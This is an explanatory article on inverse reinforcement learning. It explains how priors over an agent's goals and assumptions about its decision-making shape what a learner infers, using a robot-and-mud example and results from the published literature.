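# Inverse reinforcement learning when the learner already holds beliefs about the agent

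## What inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of using an agent's behaviour to work out what it wants. What the agent wants is represented as a reward function, a rule that scores what happens at each step. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this rule and searches for behaviour that gets a high total score. The agent and the learner watching it can each be a person or a machine.

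A robot has to bring a parcel to a door. A patch of mud lies on the direct route, and the robot goes around it, which takes two extra steps. An onlooker can conclude that mud presumably counts against a route, and that steps do too, since the robot wastes none elsewhere. The penalty for mud must be at least as large as the penalty for two steps, or the direct route would have been better, but the detour sets no upper limit on it. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this robot to explain how people might learn a machine's priorities. Their robot also gains from recharging its battery, but the onlooker learns nothing about that from the detour.

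### The task as a Markov decision process

Researchers make the onlooker's reasoning exact by writing the robot's task as a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that makes one choice after another when the results may be uncertain. It has these parts:

- the states, which record everything about the situation that matters for what happens next (here, the robot's position and whether it has recharged);
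- the actions, here a step in some direction;
- the transitions, written T(s′ | s, a), which give the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- the reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives a score to each such move;
- the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, so that a point earned t steps from now counts as γᵗ points today.

"Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action.

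A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It may pick one action outright or spread probabilities over several. Its value is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from following it:

V(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and E stands for the average over whatever chance does along the way. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

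In principle the reward function could hold a separate number for every possible move. Most of the work on demonstrations uses something more compact, a weighted sum of features:

R(s, a, s′) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … = w · φ(s, a, s′)

Each feature φ measures something about the move, and each reward weight w sets how much that feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. Lee and colleagues' robot has three features: whether it crossed mud, whether it recharged, and whether it took an action. Their weights are in the proportions −3, 3.5 and −1. Ignoring discounting, if the direct route through the mud takes k steps, it scores −k − 3 and the detour scores −k − 2, so the detour is better by one point. With a mud weight of −1.5, the robot would have crossed the mud.

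Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy equals w · μ(π), where μ(π) is the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. This equation is central to the method in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). It implies that two routes with the same discounted totals of mud, steps and recharging have the same value under every set of weights, so a learner who sees only the choice between them learns nothing about the weights.

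Abbeel and Ng also explained why someone would want to infer weights. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, and a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive well but did not believe they could write down the weights.

### Running the problem backwards

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), gave the inverse problem its usual form, which is to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. The learner is given the states, actions, transitions and discount factor, along with either the agent's whole policy or, more realistically, a finite set of demonstrations (sequences of the agent's actions). It must infer the reward R, or the weights w if R is a weighted sum.

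Economists had arrived at nearly the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, which infers people's preferences from decisions they make over time. Rawat and Rust show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the two fields have converged on similar mathematics. Revealed preference is an older, related idea in economics. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that current work on eliciting preferences mostly concerns single choices, whereas inverse reinforcement learning deals with long sequences in which each step affects the next.

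A learner that knew the robot's reward weights could work out routes for streets the robot has never visited, whereas one that copied the robot's route would have a route for only one street. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) includes this among the reasons for inferring rewards, since a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the reward function usually still applies.

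That argument assumes the learner has the right features. If the robot's map marks the muddy square as closed to traffic and the learner does not know this, the learner will attribute the detour to the mud. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns more generally that when the model omits part of the agent's situation, the inferred reward can include the effects of the agent's beliefs and constraints.

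### Why behaviour never settles the reward

Even with the right features and unlimited demonstrations, many reward functions fit the agent's behaviour. The simplest example is a reward of zero for everything. Every policy then scores zero and is therefore optimal, including the robot's detour. Ng and Russell called this general problem degeneracy.

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change how they rank routes. Weights of −6, 7 and −2 give the same ranking as −3, 3.5 and −1, so an agent that always picks the best route behaves identically under both. Lee and colleagues require the weight vector to have length one, which excludes the all-zero reward and leaves only one set of weights for each set of proportions.

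Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the optimal policy unchanged if the length of the episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* includes this condition, while Arora and Doshi state that optimal policies survive any such shift. The delivery robot, for example, loses a point for each step, and its task ends at the door. If two points are added to every step, it gains a point per step instead, so it does better by wandering than by delivering the parcel.

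Other reward functions look quite different from the true one and still lead to the same behaviour. Imagine a lawn beside the route. Give the robot ten points whenever it steps onto the lawn and take ten away whenever it steps off. Someone reading this reward function might think that the robot is fond of grass, yet no route gains anything, because each bonus comes back as a charge. The general version, potential shaping, attaches a number Φ(s) to every state, with zero at the states where the task ends, and changes the reward to

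R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The extra terms summed along any route cancel in pairs, except for −Φ at the starting state, which is the same for all routes from there. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that the change always preserves the optimal policies.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how far the ambiguity goes. Suppose the learner sees an agent that acts optimally everywhere and takes every optimal action some of the time. A second reward function fits this behaviour if and only if there is some assignment of values Ψ(s) to states such that

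E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the agent's optimal actions and for no others. One can read this as a recipe. Choose any values for the states, choose any positive penalty for each inferior action, and a reward function exists to match. Optimal behaviour thus reveals which actions are best and gives no measure of how much better they are.

Restricting the reward to three weights removes much of this freedom, since no combination of mud, recharging and steps can express the lawn bonus. Some freedom remains, because mud weights of −3 and −30, with the step weight at −1, both send the robot around the patch.

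An agent that sometimes errs reveals more about its reward than one that never does, provided the learner knows how it errs. If the agent makes worse mistakes less often, the frequency of each mistake indicates how much reward it loses. For two common models of this kind, Skalse and colleagues show that the learner can detect rescaling of the reward, but still can't detect potential shaping. Detecting rescaling requires knowing how reliable the agent is, because doubling all the agent's reward weights and halving its sensitivity to them leaves its behaviour unchanged. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example of a reward that still fits the behaviour. Under one of these models, a learner can set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability with which the agent takes it. This reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain it, because it is just a restatement of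 how often the agent takes each action.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that the standard example of a constant reward, under which any behaviour is optimal, wrongly suggests that the reward can never be recovered. In models where the agent also favours randomness in its choices, a constant reward does not explain every behaviour. The objection is fair, but identifying a unique reward still requires further assumptions. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), if the reward depends only on the state and the transitions meet a certain condition, the learner can recover the reward up to an added constant. If the reward may also depend on the action, it can still be reshaped without changing the behaviour, however rich the data.

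### When the ambiguity matters

For some purposes, the learner doesn't need to recover the true reward function. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm finds a policy that does nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward function. They acknowledged that the algorithm may never recover that function, since it only has to match the expert's accumulated features. By the same reasoning, Arora and Doshi advise against scoring an inferred reward by its numerical distance from the true one. They prefer to measure how much value is lost, under the true reward, when someone acts on the inferred one.

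The ambiguity starts to matter when the environment changes. A robot makes the same choice about a two-step detour whether its mud weight is −3 or −30, but a different choice about a ten-step one, so an observer who inferred the wrong weight from the short detour will mispredict the robot on the long one. The problem can be much worse when the reward may depend on where a move ends up. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for such rewards, if the transitions differ in enough places, a reward that fits the old environment perfectly can be practically arbitrary in the new one. A changed environment can also reduce the ambiguity, as when watching the robot face the ten-step detour lets the observer distinguish −3 from −30. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that, for agents that favour some randomness, behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can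 determine the reward.

When several reward functions fit the same demonstrations, the learner needs something besides the data to choose among them. Ng and Russell used rules of thumb. They looked for the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, and, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes, they added an adjustable penalty that favours rewards that are zero in most states. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, describe this choice as one of the main differences between methods. They also report that most methods that never mention a prior (the probabilities a learner gives to possible reward functions before seeing a demonstration) still amount to a search under one.

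### Machines that watch people, and people who watch machines

In most of this research the learner is a machine and the agent is a person. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a 2024 project on Google Maps, which used 110 million trips to estimate what travellers want from a route. Its model had 360 million parameters and improved a measure of global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a cooperative game played by a person and a robot. Both are rewarded according to the person's reward function, which the robot does not know at the start.

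In the delivery robot example, the roles are reversed, and a person infers the goals of a machine. Lee and colleagues have in mind an engineer who must certify a robot's navigation, or the new owner of a robot vacuum cleaner who wonders how much of the floor to clear. The equations stay the same, but designers who would write a machine learner's assumptions themselves have to guess the ones a human learner already holds. The people who built the robot know its weights, so their difficulty is communicating them. Lee and colleagues doubt that most people could derive the robot's behaviour from a list of weights, and they cite an earlier study which suggests that people understand a robot's policy better when demonstrations accompany the numbers.

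Choosing those demonstrations well is a problem in machine teaching, where a teacher who already knows the answer chooses the examples from which a learner with a known way of learning will learn most. In the version that Lee and colleagues use, the teacher knows the optimal policy π* and has a model M of how the learner turns demonstrations into a policy. From the available demonstrations, the teacher picks a set D of fixed size n so that the policy the learner recovers from D is as close as possible to π*. The learner can also be a person, in which case M is a theory of how that person reasons, and the accuracy of that theory limits how good the teaching can be.

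Such a theory has to include what the onlooker believed before the robot moved. Some of those beliefs concern what the agent wants. An onlooker who has seen wheels clog already expects mud to lower the robot's score, and needs little further evidence. Other beliefs concern how the agent decides. An onlooker who thinks the robot steers badly may attribute the two extra steps to clumsiness and learn nothing about mud. An onlooker can also have a view on whether the agent is trying to teach. If the robot is only delivering a parcel, the detour shows which route scored best, but if the onlooker thinks the robot chose this street and this route as a lesson, that choice is also evidence.

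## The learner's prior over the agent's goals

Inverse reinforcement learning methods differ in what they assume about the learner's prior beliefs about the agent's goals, though in many methods these assumptions are implicit. A hypothetical example with invented numbers makes the methods easier to compare.

The robot loses 1 point for every extra step and 3 points for crossing a patch of mud. The learner knows that the mud penalty is 1, 3 or 5 points, but not which. On the first street, the robot takes two extra steps to avoid the mud. On the second street, a detour would take four extra steps, so the robot walks through the mud.

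### Ruling rewards out

If the learner is sure that the robot always takes the best route, then the first street shows that the penalty for mud is at least 2 points, and the second shows that it is at most 4. The only one of the three candidates in that range is 3 points.

Constraint methods work this way in general. Each choice yields an inequality that rules out half of the space of possible reward weights. The weights that satisfy all the inequalities form the behaviour equivalence class, the set of all reward functions under which the observed demonstration is optimal. The learner starts out treating every reward function as possible and ends with no reason to prefer one of the remaining functions over another. If the penalty for mud could be any amount, every value from 2 to 4 would remain equally plausible.

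This becomes a problem when the learner has to act. On a third street, suppose the direct route crosses two patches of mud and the detour takes five extra steps. A mud cost of 2.1 favours the direct route, while the true cost of 3 favours the detour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods by how they handle such cases. Some use any surviving reward function. Others choose the behaviour with the smallest worst-case loss, which here is the detour, because it could lose at most one point while the direct route could lose three. A third group averages over the surviving reward functions, which requires a weight for each, and therefore a prior.

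The worst-case approach also needs an extra assumption. Any reward that has not been ruled out can be scaled up without limit, and the possible loss grows with it, so the published version restricts every reward to between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli object that nobody can tell what bias this particular limit introduces.

Constraints also don't allow for mistakes by the agent. If the robot had taken the four-step detour by accident, the learner would have concluded that the penalty for mud is at least 4 points and ruled out the true value.

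### Matching feature counts

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with imperfect behaviour by giving every path some probability. Their learner adds up the features along the demonstrated paths, such as miles of interstate or the number of left turns. It then considers every probability distribution over paths that would produce the same totals on average. There are usually many, and it picks the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as the totals allow. When actions have certain results, this distribution has the form

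P(path | w) = exp(w · f) / Z(w)

where f holds the path's feature totals, w holds the reward weights, and Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward.

The learner adjusts its weights until the totals they predict match the demonstrated totals. In the mud example, if the learner already knows that a step costs 1, it only has to match the number of mud crossings, which was one across the two streets. With a mud cost of 3, the formula gives crossing probabilities of 0.27 on the first street and 0.73 on the second, which add up to one expected crossing. A lower cost would predict more crossings and a higher cost fewer, so the method returns 3.

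The entropy principle keeps the learner from favouring particular paths without evidence, but it is not a prior over rewards. Ziebart and colleagues choose the reward weights that make the demonstrations most probable. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim proved that this gives the same answer as a Bayesian learner who starts with a uniform prior and reports only the most probable reward. They also found that a simplified form of maximum margin planning, which looks for a reward that puts the demonstrated behaviour well ahead of the alternatives, corresponds to a Gaussian prior. Ziebart and colleagues mention a variant of their method that allows for error in the measured totals by penalising the absolute size of the weights. The equivalent prior has a sharp peak at zero, so this learner expects most features to matter little.

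Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They fitted the weights of 22 road features on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403. The most likely route under their model shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took. Maximum margin planning reached 75.3 per cent, and choosing the fastest route reached 72.4 per cent.

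In the taxi test, a model that assigns probabilities one action at a time, as Bayesian methods usually do, reached 77.3 per cent. This model and the maximum entropy model can disagree even when they use the same reward. If three routes are equally good and two of them share the first stretch of road, the action-by-action model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third. The test therefore compared theories of how drivers choose, and is weak evidence about which prior is best.

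### Multiplying a prior by a likelihood

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the prior explicit. Their learner starts with a probability P(R) for each reward function R. After seeing a demonstration D, it updates by Bayes' theorem:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) · P(R) / P(D)

The result is called the posterior. The likelihood, P(D | R), is the probability of the demonstration if R were the agent's reward. P(D) is the same for every R and only makes the probabilities add up to one. Choi and Kim write the likelihood as a product over the observed states s and actions a:

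P(D | R) = ∏ exp(β Q\*(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′; R))

Here Q\*(s, a; R) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The sum runs over all actions a′ available in that state, and β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the agent picks better actions. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still combines a stated prior with this likelihood.

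Ramachandran and Amir proposed different priors for different kinds of problem. All but the last treat the reward r in each state as independent of the others:

- A uniform prior, for a learner with no opinion, gives equal weight to all rewards between −Rmax and Rmax.
- A Gaussian prior, proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²), or a Laplacian prior, proportional to exp(−|r|/2σ), suits problems in which most states have negligible rewards.
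- A Beta prior, proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)) with x = r/Rmax, has peaks at both ends of the range. It suits planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones.
- An Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets, links the rewards of neighbouring states. Ramachandran and Amir designed it for adventure games, where it rarely matters whether a door is locked once the player has the treasure.

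"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proves that, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. Ng and Russell's rule of thumb, to prefer rewards that are zero in most states, is therefore equivalent to a belief about the agent.

The mud example uses β = 1. With only two routes, the likelihood is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards. A robot that loses 1, 3 or 5 points for mud takes the two-step detour with probability 0.27, 0.73 or 0.95, respectively, and walks through the mud on the second street with probability 0.95, 0.73 or 0.27. One learner starts with equal priors on the three losses. Another is fairly sure that the loss is 1 point, and its priors are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Its first update multiplies these priors by the three detour probabilities,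 which gives 0.215, 0.073 and 0.095, and then divides each product by their sum.

| | Mud costs 1 | Mud costs 3 (true) | Mud costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal priors | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| after the two-step detour | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| after the walk through mud | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Prior that favours cheap mud | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| after the two-step detour | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| after the walk through mud | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

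The same two demonstrations lead the first learner to the true cost of mud but leave the second learner far from it. The detour weakens the second learner's mistaken belief that the cost is 1, but the walk through the mud then strengthens it, from 0.56 to 0.72. Walking through mud to save four steps is mainly evidence against a cost of 5, and almost all the probability that 5 loses goes to 1, while the true value stays at 0.19. Someone who chose these demonstrations for a learner with equal priors would have chosen well, but would not know that the walk through the mud misleads the second learner.

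The learner may still need to turn its posterior into a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir proved that planning with the average reward under the posterior minimises expected loss. Choi and Kim object that this average includes many rewards that are inconsistent with the demonstrations, and can itself be inconsistent with them. In their example, an agent moves along a chain of five states, and the prior is centred on the true reward. Planning with the average reward still gives the wrong action in the first state, and with a uniform prior it does so in the first two states. Planning with the most probable reward gives the right action in every state. The two results are compatible because minimising expected loss over the posterior doesn't guarantee agreement with the demonstrations.

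Choi and Kim also measured how much a correct prior helps. They drew reward weights for simulated grids from a Gaussian distribution and gave each method ten demonstrations of 50 steps. On a grid with 36 weights, their method's estimate was 4.45 away from the true weights with a uniform prior and 0.83 away with the true Gaussian prior. The resulting policies were about equally good, losing 0.13 and 0.16 of value respectively. With 1,024 weights, the true prior also improved the policy, cutting the loss from 2.17 to 0.87. In a small problem, a poor prior can therefore distort the estimate of what the agent values without making the learner's policy worse.

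A wrong prior doesn't always ruin the result. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) drew the rewards for their main tests from Gaussian distributions but gave the learner a uniform prior, and it still came much closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm. However, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) found in exploratory experiments that the success of Ramachandran and Amir's method depended mostly on the reward function from which its search began, so an arbitrary starting point can influence the answer like a second prior. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, the 2011 paper, puts a prior on policies as well as on rewards, so the learner can also be unsure how reliably the agent chooses.

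### Why a uniform prior isn't neutral

A uniform prior over rewards, which seems natural for a learner who knows nothing, usually makes some behaviours more probable than others. Suppose the learner considers every penalty for crossing mud from 0 to 10 points equally likely. A robot that always takes the best route makes a two-step detour whenever the penalty is more than 2, so this learner expects the detour with probability 0.8 before it has seen anything. Lazzati and Metelli proved that a uniform prior in the style of Ramachandran and Amir makes one policy more probable than another in some environments.

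They then constructed priors without the bias by limiting the values that the rewards produce, rather than the rewards themselves. Every deterministic policy is then equally likely to be optimal in the environment for which they build the prior. For an optimal expert, the average of the surviving rewards gives 1 to the action the expert took in each state it visited and 0 to every other action there. Under the maximum entropy model, the average is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes the action. Rawat and Rust had used that same reward as their example of one that fits behaviour perfectly without explaining it.

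When Lazzati and Metelli planned with these averages on a grid with the directions of movement swapped, the new policies mostly repeated the expert's actions. A learner that removes every assumption about the agent's goals therefore comes close to just imitating the agent, and loses much of the benefit of inferring a reward.

### When more demonstrations overcome a prior

Under Bayes' theorem, each demonstration multiplies the odds between two rewards by the ratio of its probabilities under those rewards. The robot's choices on the two streets together multiply the odds of a mud cost of 3 against a cost of 1 by about 2.09. The learner who favoured a low mud cost starts at odds of 1 to 8. If the robot repeats both choices, the true value of 3 becomes more probable than 1 after three rounds, at 0.50 against 0.44, and reaches 0.99 after ten. This rate is realistic because a robot whose mud cost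 is really 3 provides exactly this much evidence on average.

Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, proved a general result of this kind, which they describe as the first for a Bayesian method of inverse reinforcement learning. Their learner estimates the likelihood from earlier tasks whose rewards it knows. The prior must give some probability to reward functions that predict behaviour arbitrarily close to the behaviour under the true reward, and the earlier tasks must cover the range of possible rewards. As the learner gets more demonstrations and more data from earlier tasks, almost all of the posterior probability settles on rewards that predict nearly the same behaviour as the true one. The theorem doesn't include a rate for this, and Mandyam and colleagues wrote it for settings such as medicine, where demonstrations are scarce.

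They also tried turning the earlier tasks into an informative prior for an existing method. In simulated sepsis treatment, this made the results highly variable, which they attribute to the prior's large variance. Their own method, which used the earlier tasks in the likelihood, did as well or better with fewer than 1,000 demonstrations.

Simulations in *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) show a related kind of error fading with time. The agent was learning which of four options gave the highest rewards, and the observer assumed the wrong variance for the agent's prior about one of them. The observer's errors were largest at the start and generally shrank over 2,000 choices.

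Some errors persist however many demonstrations the learner sees. The clearest case is a prior of zero, because zero times any likelihood is still zero. Suppose a learner rules out a mud cost of 3 and splits its belief equally between 1 and 5. The two demonstrations don't change its belief, because both values explain them equally well. Over a long and naturally varying series of choices, its confidence would swing back and forth between the two wrong values. If it allowed only 1 and 4, it would become certain of 4.

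A missing feature is worse, because more data can lead the learner away from a correct belief. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for walking through mud and 4 points for passing close to pedestrians, who stand beside the mud on the first street only. It takes the detour on that street 95 per cent of the time and walks through the mud on the second street 95 per cent of the time. A learner whose only features are mud and steps can't represent the pedestrians, so the mud penalty that best fits the robot's behaviour is 3. Even a learner that gave the correct penalty a prior of 0.8 will eventually become certain of 3. The theorem of Mandyam and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it assumes, as they state, that the features capture everything relevant.

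Finally, demonstrations cannot change the learner's relative belief in rewards that produce the same behaviour. If the robot never errs, mud costs of 2.5 and 3.5 lead to identical choices on both streets, so a learner who starts out finding 2.5 four times as likely as 3.5 will still do so after a thousand demonstrations there. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes fully deterministic experts from its analysis for a related reason: its results depend on some randomness in the expert's choices. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that we should expect such ambiguity to be irreducible, since an agent can have different reasons for doing the same thing. Where it is irreducible, the learner's choice between those rewards will always depend on its prior.

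### Starting from a guess about the agent's costs

A learner can also use prior beliefs without assigning a probability to every reward function. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (Junca and Leiva, 2025) gives the learner a single guess, ĉ, about the agent's costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. If the agent is optimal, the learner chooses the cost function closest to ĉ among those that make the agent's behaviour optimal. In the mud example, with the step cost fixed and any mud cost allowed, a learner who guessed a mud cost of 1 would move to 2, the nearest value consistent with the agent's behaviour on both streets. A learner who guessed 3.5 would keep that value.

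An agent that makes mistakes may not be optimal under any of the permitted cost functions. Junca and Leiva therefore replace the strict requirement with a compromise. The learner looks for the cost function c that minimises

α‖c − ĉ‖² + [ρ(expert) − ρ(best)]

The first term is the squared distance from the guess. In the second, ρ is the expected discounted cost of a policy under c, so the bracket measures how far the expert falls short of the best policy. The number α sets how much the learner trusts its guess relative to the demonstrations. When α = 0, the prior disappears and the problem reduces to an earlier formulation of apprenticeship learning. In Choi and Kim's terms, solving the problem with a positive α amounts to finding the most probable reward under a Gaussian prior centred on the guess.

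The learner's initial guess about the expert's goals has to come from a source other than the demonstrations, such as market prices or physical limits. Junca and Leiva warn that a guess inferred from the expert's behaviour would already agree with that behaviour, so there would be no trade-off between staying close to the guess and explaining the behaviour.

They prove that the exact solution includes a policy that is optimal for the learned costs. They also give an algorithm that, on average, comes within any chosen error ε of the objective's best value. The number of iterations it may need grows with the cube of the number of states and the square of the number of actions, though much more slowly when α = 0. These guarantees apply to the compromise and don't ensure that the learned costs are close to the true ones, which still depends on the guess and the expert.

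All the tests were simulations. In the first, a shop holds up to 15 units of a product and faces an average demand of 10. Ordering a unit costs 3, storing it costs 0.5, and selling it brings in 15. The expert acted as if ordering cost 5 and storage cost 8, and so kept too little stock. Junca and Leiva gave the learner initial guesses of 4 for ordering, 2 for storage and 14 for sales, and set α to 0.1. The learned policy matched the optimal one except at the five highest stock levels, where it ordered one or two units. The learner's estimate for sales rose to 14.1. Its ordering cost fell to 3.4, closer to the true value, but its storage cost rose to 2.3, further from the true value and towards the expert's mistaken 8.

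To test wrong priors, Junca and Leiva used an optimal expert and distorted each figure in the guess by up to 100 per cent. The error in the learned costs grew with the distortion. In a separate test, they kept the poor expert and gave the learner the true costs as its guess, which is the most favourable case possible for trusting the prior. Raising α then brought the learned costs closer to the truth, and the learned policy outperformed the expert at every setting.

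In a more realistic test on a grid with obstacles, the guess was correct for a random half of the obstacles and half of the goals, and zero everywhere else. A moderate α made the learned costs more accurate, but too large a value could hide obstacles that were missing from the guess and that the expert had seldom passed. Junca and Leiva leave open how to choose α. The right value depends on how good the guess is and how often the expert errs, and the learner may know neither.

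## The learner's beliefs about how the agent makes decisions

To update its beliefs after seeing the robot's detour, a learner needs to know how likely a robot with a given mud penalty would be to take it. This likelihood comes from the decision model, which is the learner's belief about how the agent turns its goals into actions, including how often it errs. The decision model is separate from the prior over goals, so two onlookers can agree on which mud penalties are plausible and still draw opposite conclusions from the same detour if one thinks the robot chooses routes well and the other thinks its controls are wired backwards.

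### The Boltzmann rule

The likelihood in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning already contains a model of how the agent makes decisions, called Boltzmann rationality. The agent chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β Q\*(s, a)), where Q\*(s, a) is the action's value and β is the rationality parameter. With two options, the odds in favour of the better one are exp(β × the difference in value). At β = 1, the agent picks an option that is better by one point 73 per cent of the time, and one that is better by three points 95 per cent of the time, so larger mistakes are rarer than smaller ones. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect choice. A negative β describes an agent that tends to pick the worse option.

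Suppose a learner gives equal priors to mud costs of 1, 3 and 5 points and sees the robot take two extra steps to avoid the mud. What it concludes depends on the β it assumes:

| Assumed β | Mud costs 1 | Mud costs 3 (true) | Mud costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (almost never errs) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 (close to random) | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| −1 (prefers the worse route) | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

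The learner who assumes β = 0.1 learns almost nothing from the detour, because a robot this erratic would take it about half the time whatever the cost of mud. This learner would need to see about seven detours to shift the odds between mud costs of 5 and 1 as far as one detour does at β = 1. The learner who assumes β = −1 wrongly takes the robot's choice as evidence that the detour was the worse route, and therefore that the cost of mud is low. Seeing more detours would make it more confident in that conclusion.

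### Why behaviour can't reveal both the goal and the decision procedure

A learner that doesn't know how the agent decides might hope to work this out from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that this is impossible without further assumptions. Instead of β they use something more general, a planner, which is any rule that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, bias and error. They also let the learner know the agent's whole policy from the start, so further observation can't help. The argument runs as follows:

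1. Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. A planner that ignores rewards and always takes the detour will do so whether mud costs 5 points or earns 5.
2. The usual cure for this much freedom is to prefer simple explanations. One can measure the simplicity of a planner and a reward together by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them.
3. No such pair can be much simpler than the policy, since running the planner on the reward produces the policy.
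4. Some absurd pairs are almost as simple as the policy. One has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that just follows the policy. Another has a reward of one point for whatever the agent happens to do, and a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward.
5. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complicated, because it has to specify where and by how much the agent falls short of its goals.
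6. A learner that prefers simplicity will therefore prefer an absurd pair to the reasonable one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair is complicated, and they support this with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of these buyers would have to include the size of the effect for each product, which seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument.

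A preference for simplicity also can't distinguish an agent that wants something from one that wants the opposite and is consistently bad at getting it. This problem doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we start with the correct planner and reward, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse the signs back before it chooses, the behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer. In the mud example, a robot that loses 3 points for mud and 1 for each step, with β = 1, chooses between routes exactly like a robot that gains those points and has β = −1.

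These results require only that the programming language be reasonable, since one could invent a language in which the correct pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered penalising programs that run slowly, and found that this doesn't make the simplicity preference work.

### What a learner can add

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and failings. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions.

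The most common belief about how the agent makes decisions is that it is nearly rational. If the learner assumes that β is positive, it can reject both the robot that loves mud and chooses badly and the planner that ignores rewards. This works when the agent's errors are random, but many errors aren't. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a short-sighted person on a grid who heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond the few steps they plan ahead. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

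An agent's false belief can be just as misleading. Suppose a robot loses only 1 point for mud, but its map shows every detour as two steps shorter than it is. On the first street, the map shows no extra steps for the detour, so at β = 1 the robot takes it 73 per cent of the time. A robot that has a correct map and loses 3 points for mud does the same. The two robots also match on the second street, where the detour really takes four extra steps, and on any other street with a single patch of mud. A learner that assumes the map is correct will therefore become certain, wrongly, that the first robot loses 3 points for mud.

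Tasks with known goals can expose the error. Suppose both robots are on a street with no mud, where one route is two steps longer than the other and the learner knows that each step subtracts a point. The robot with the correct map takes the longer route 12 per cent of the time, and the robot with the false map takes it half the time. The same test rules out a negative β, because a robot that preferred the worse option would usually take the longer route. The learner still has to assume that the robot decides in the same way on muddy streets, because the test can't establish this.

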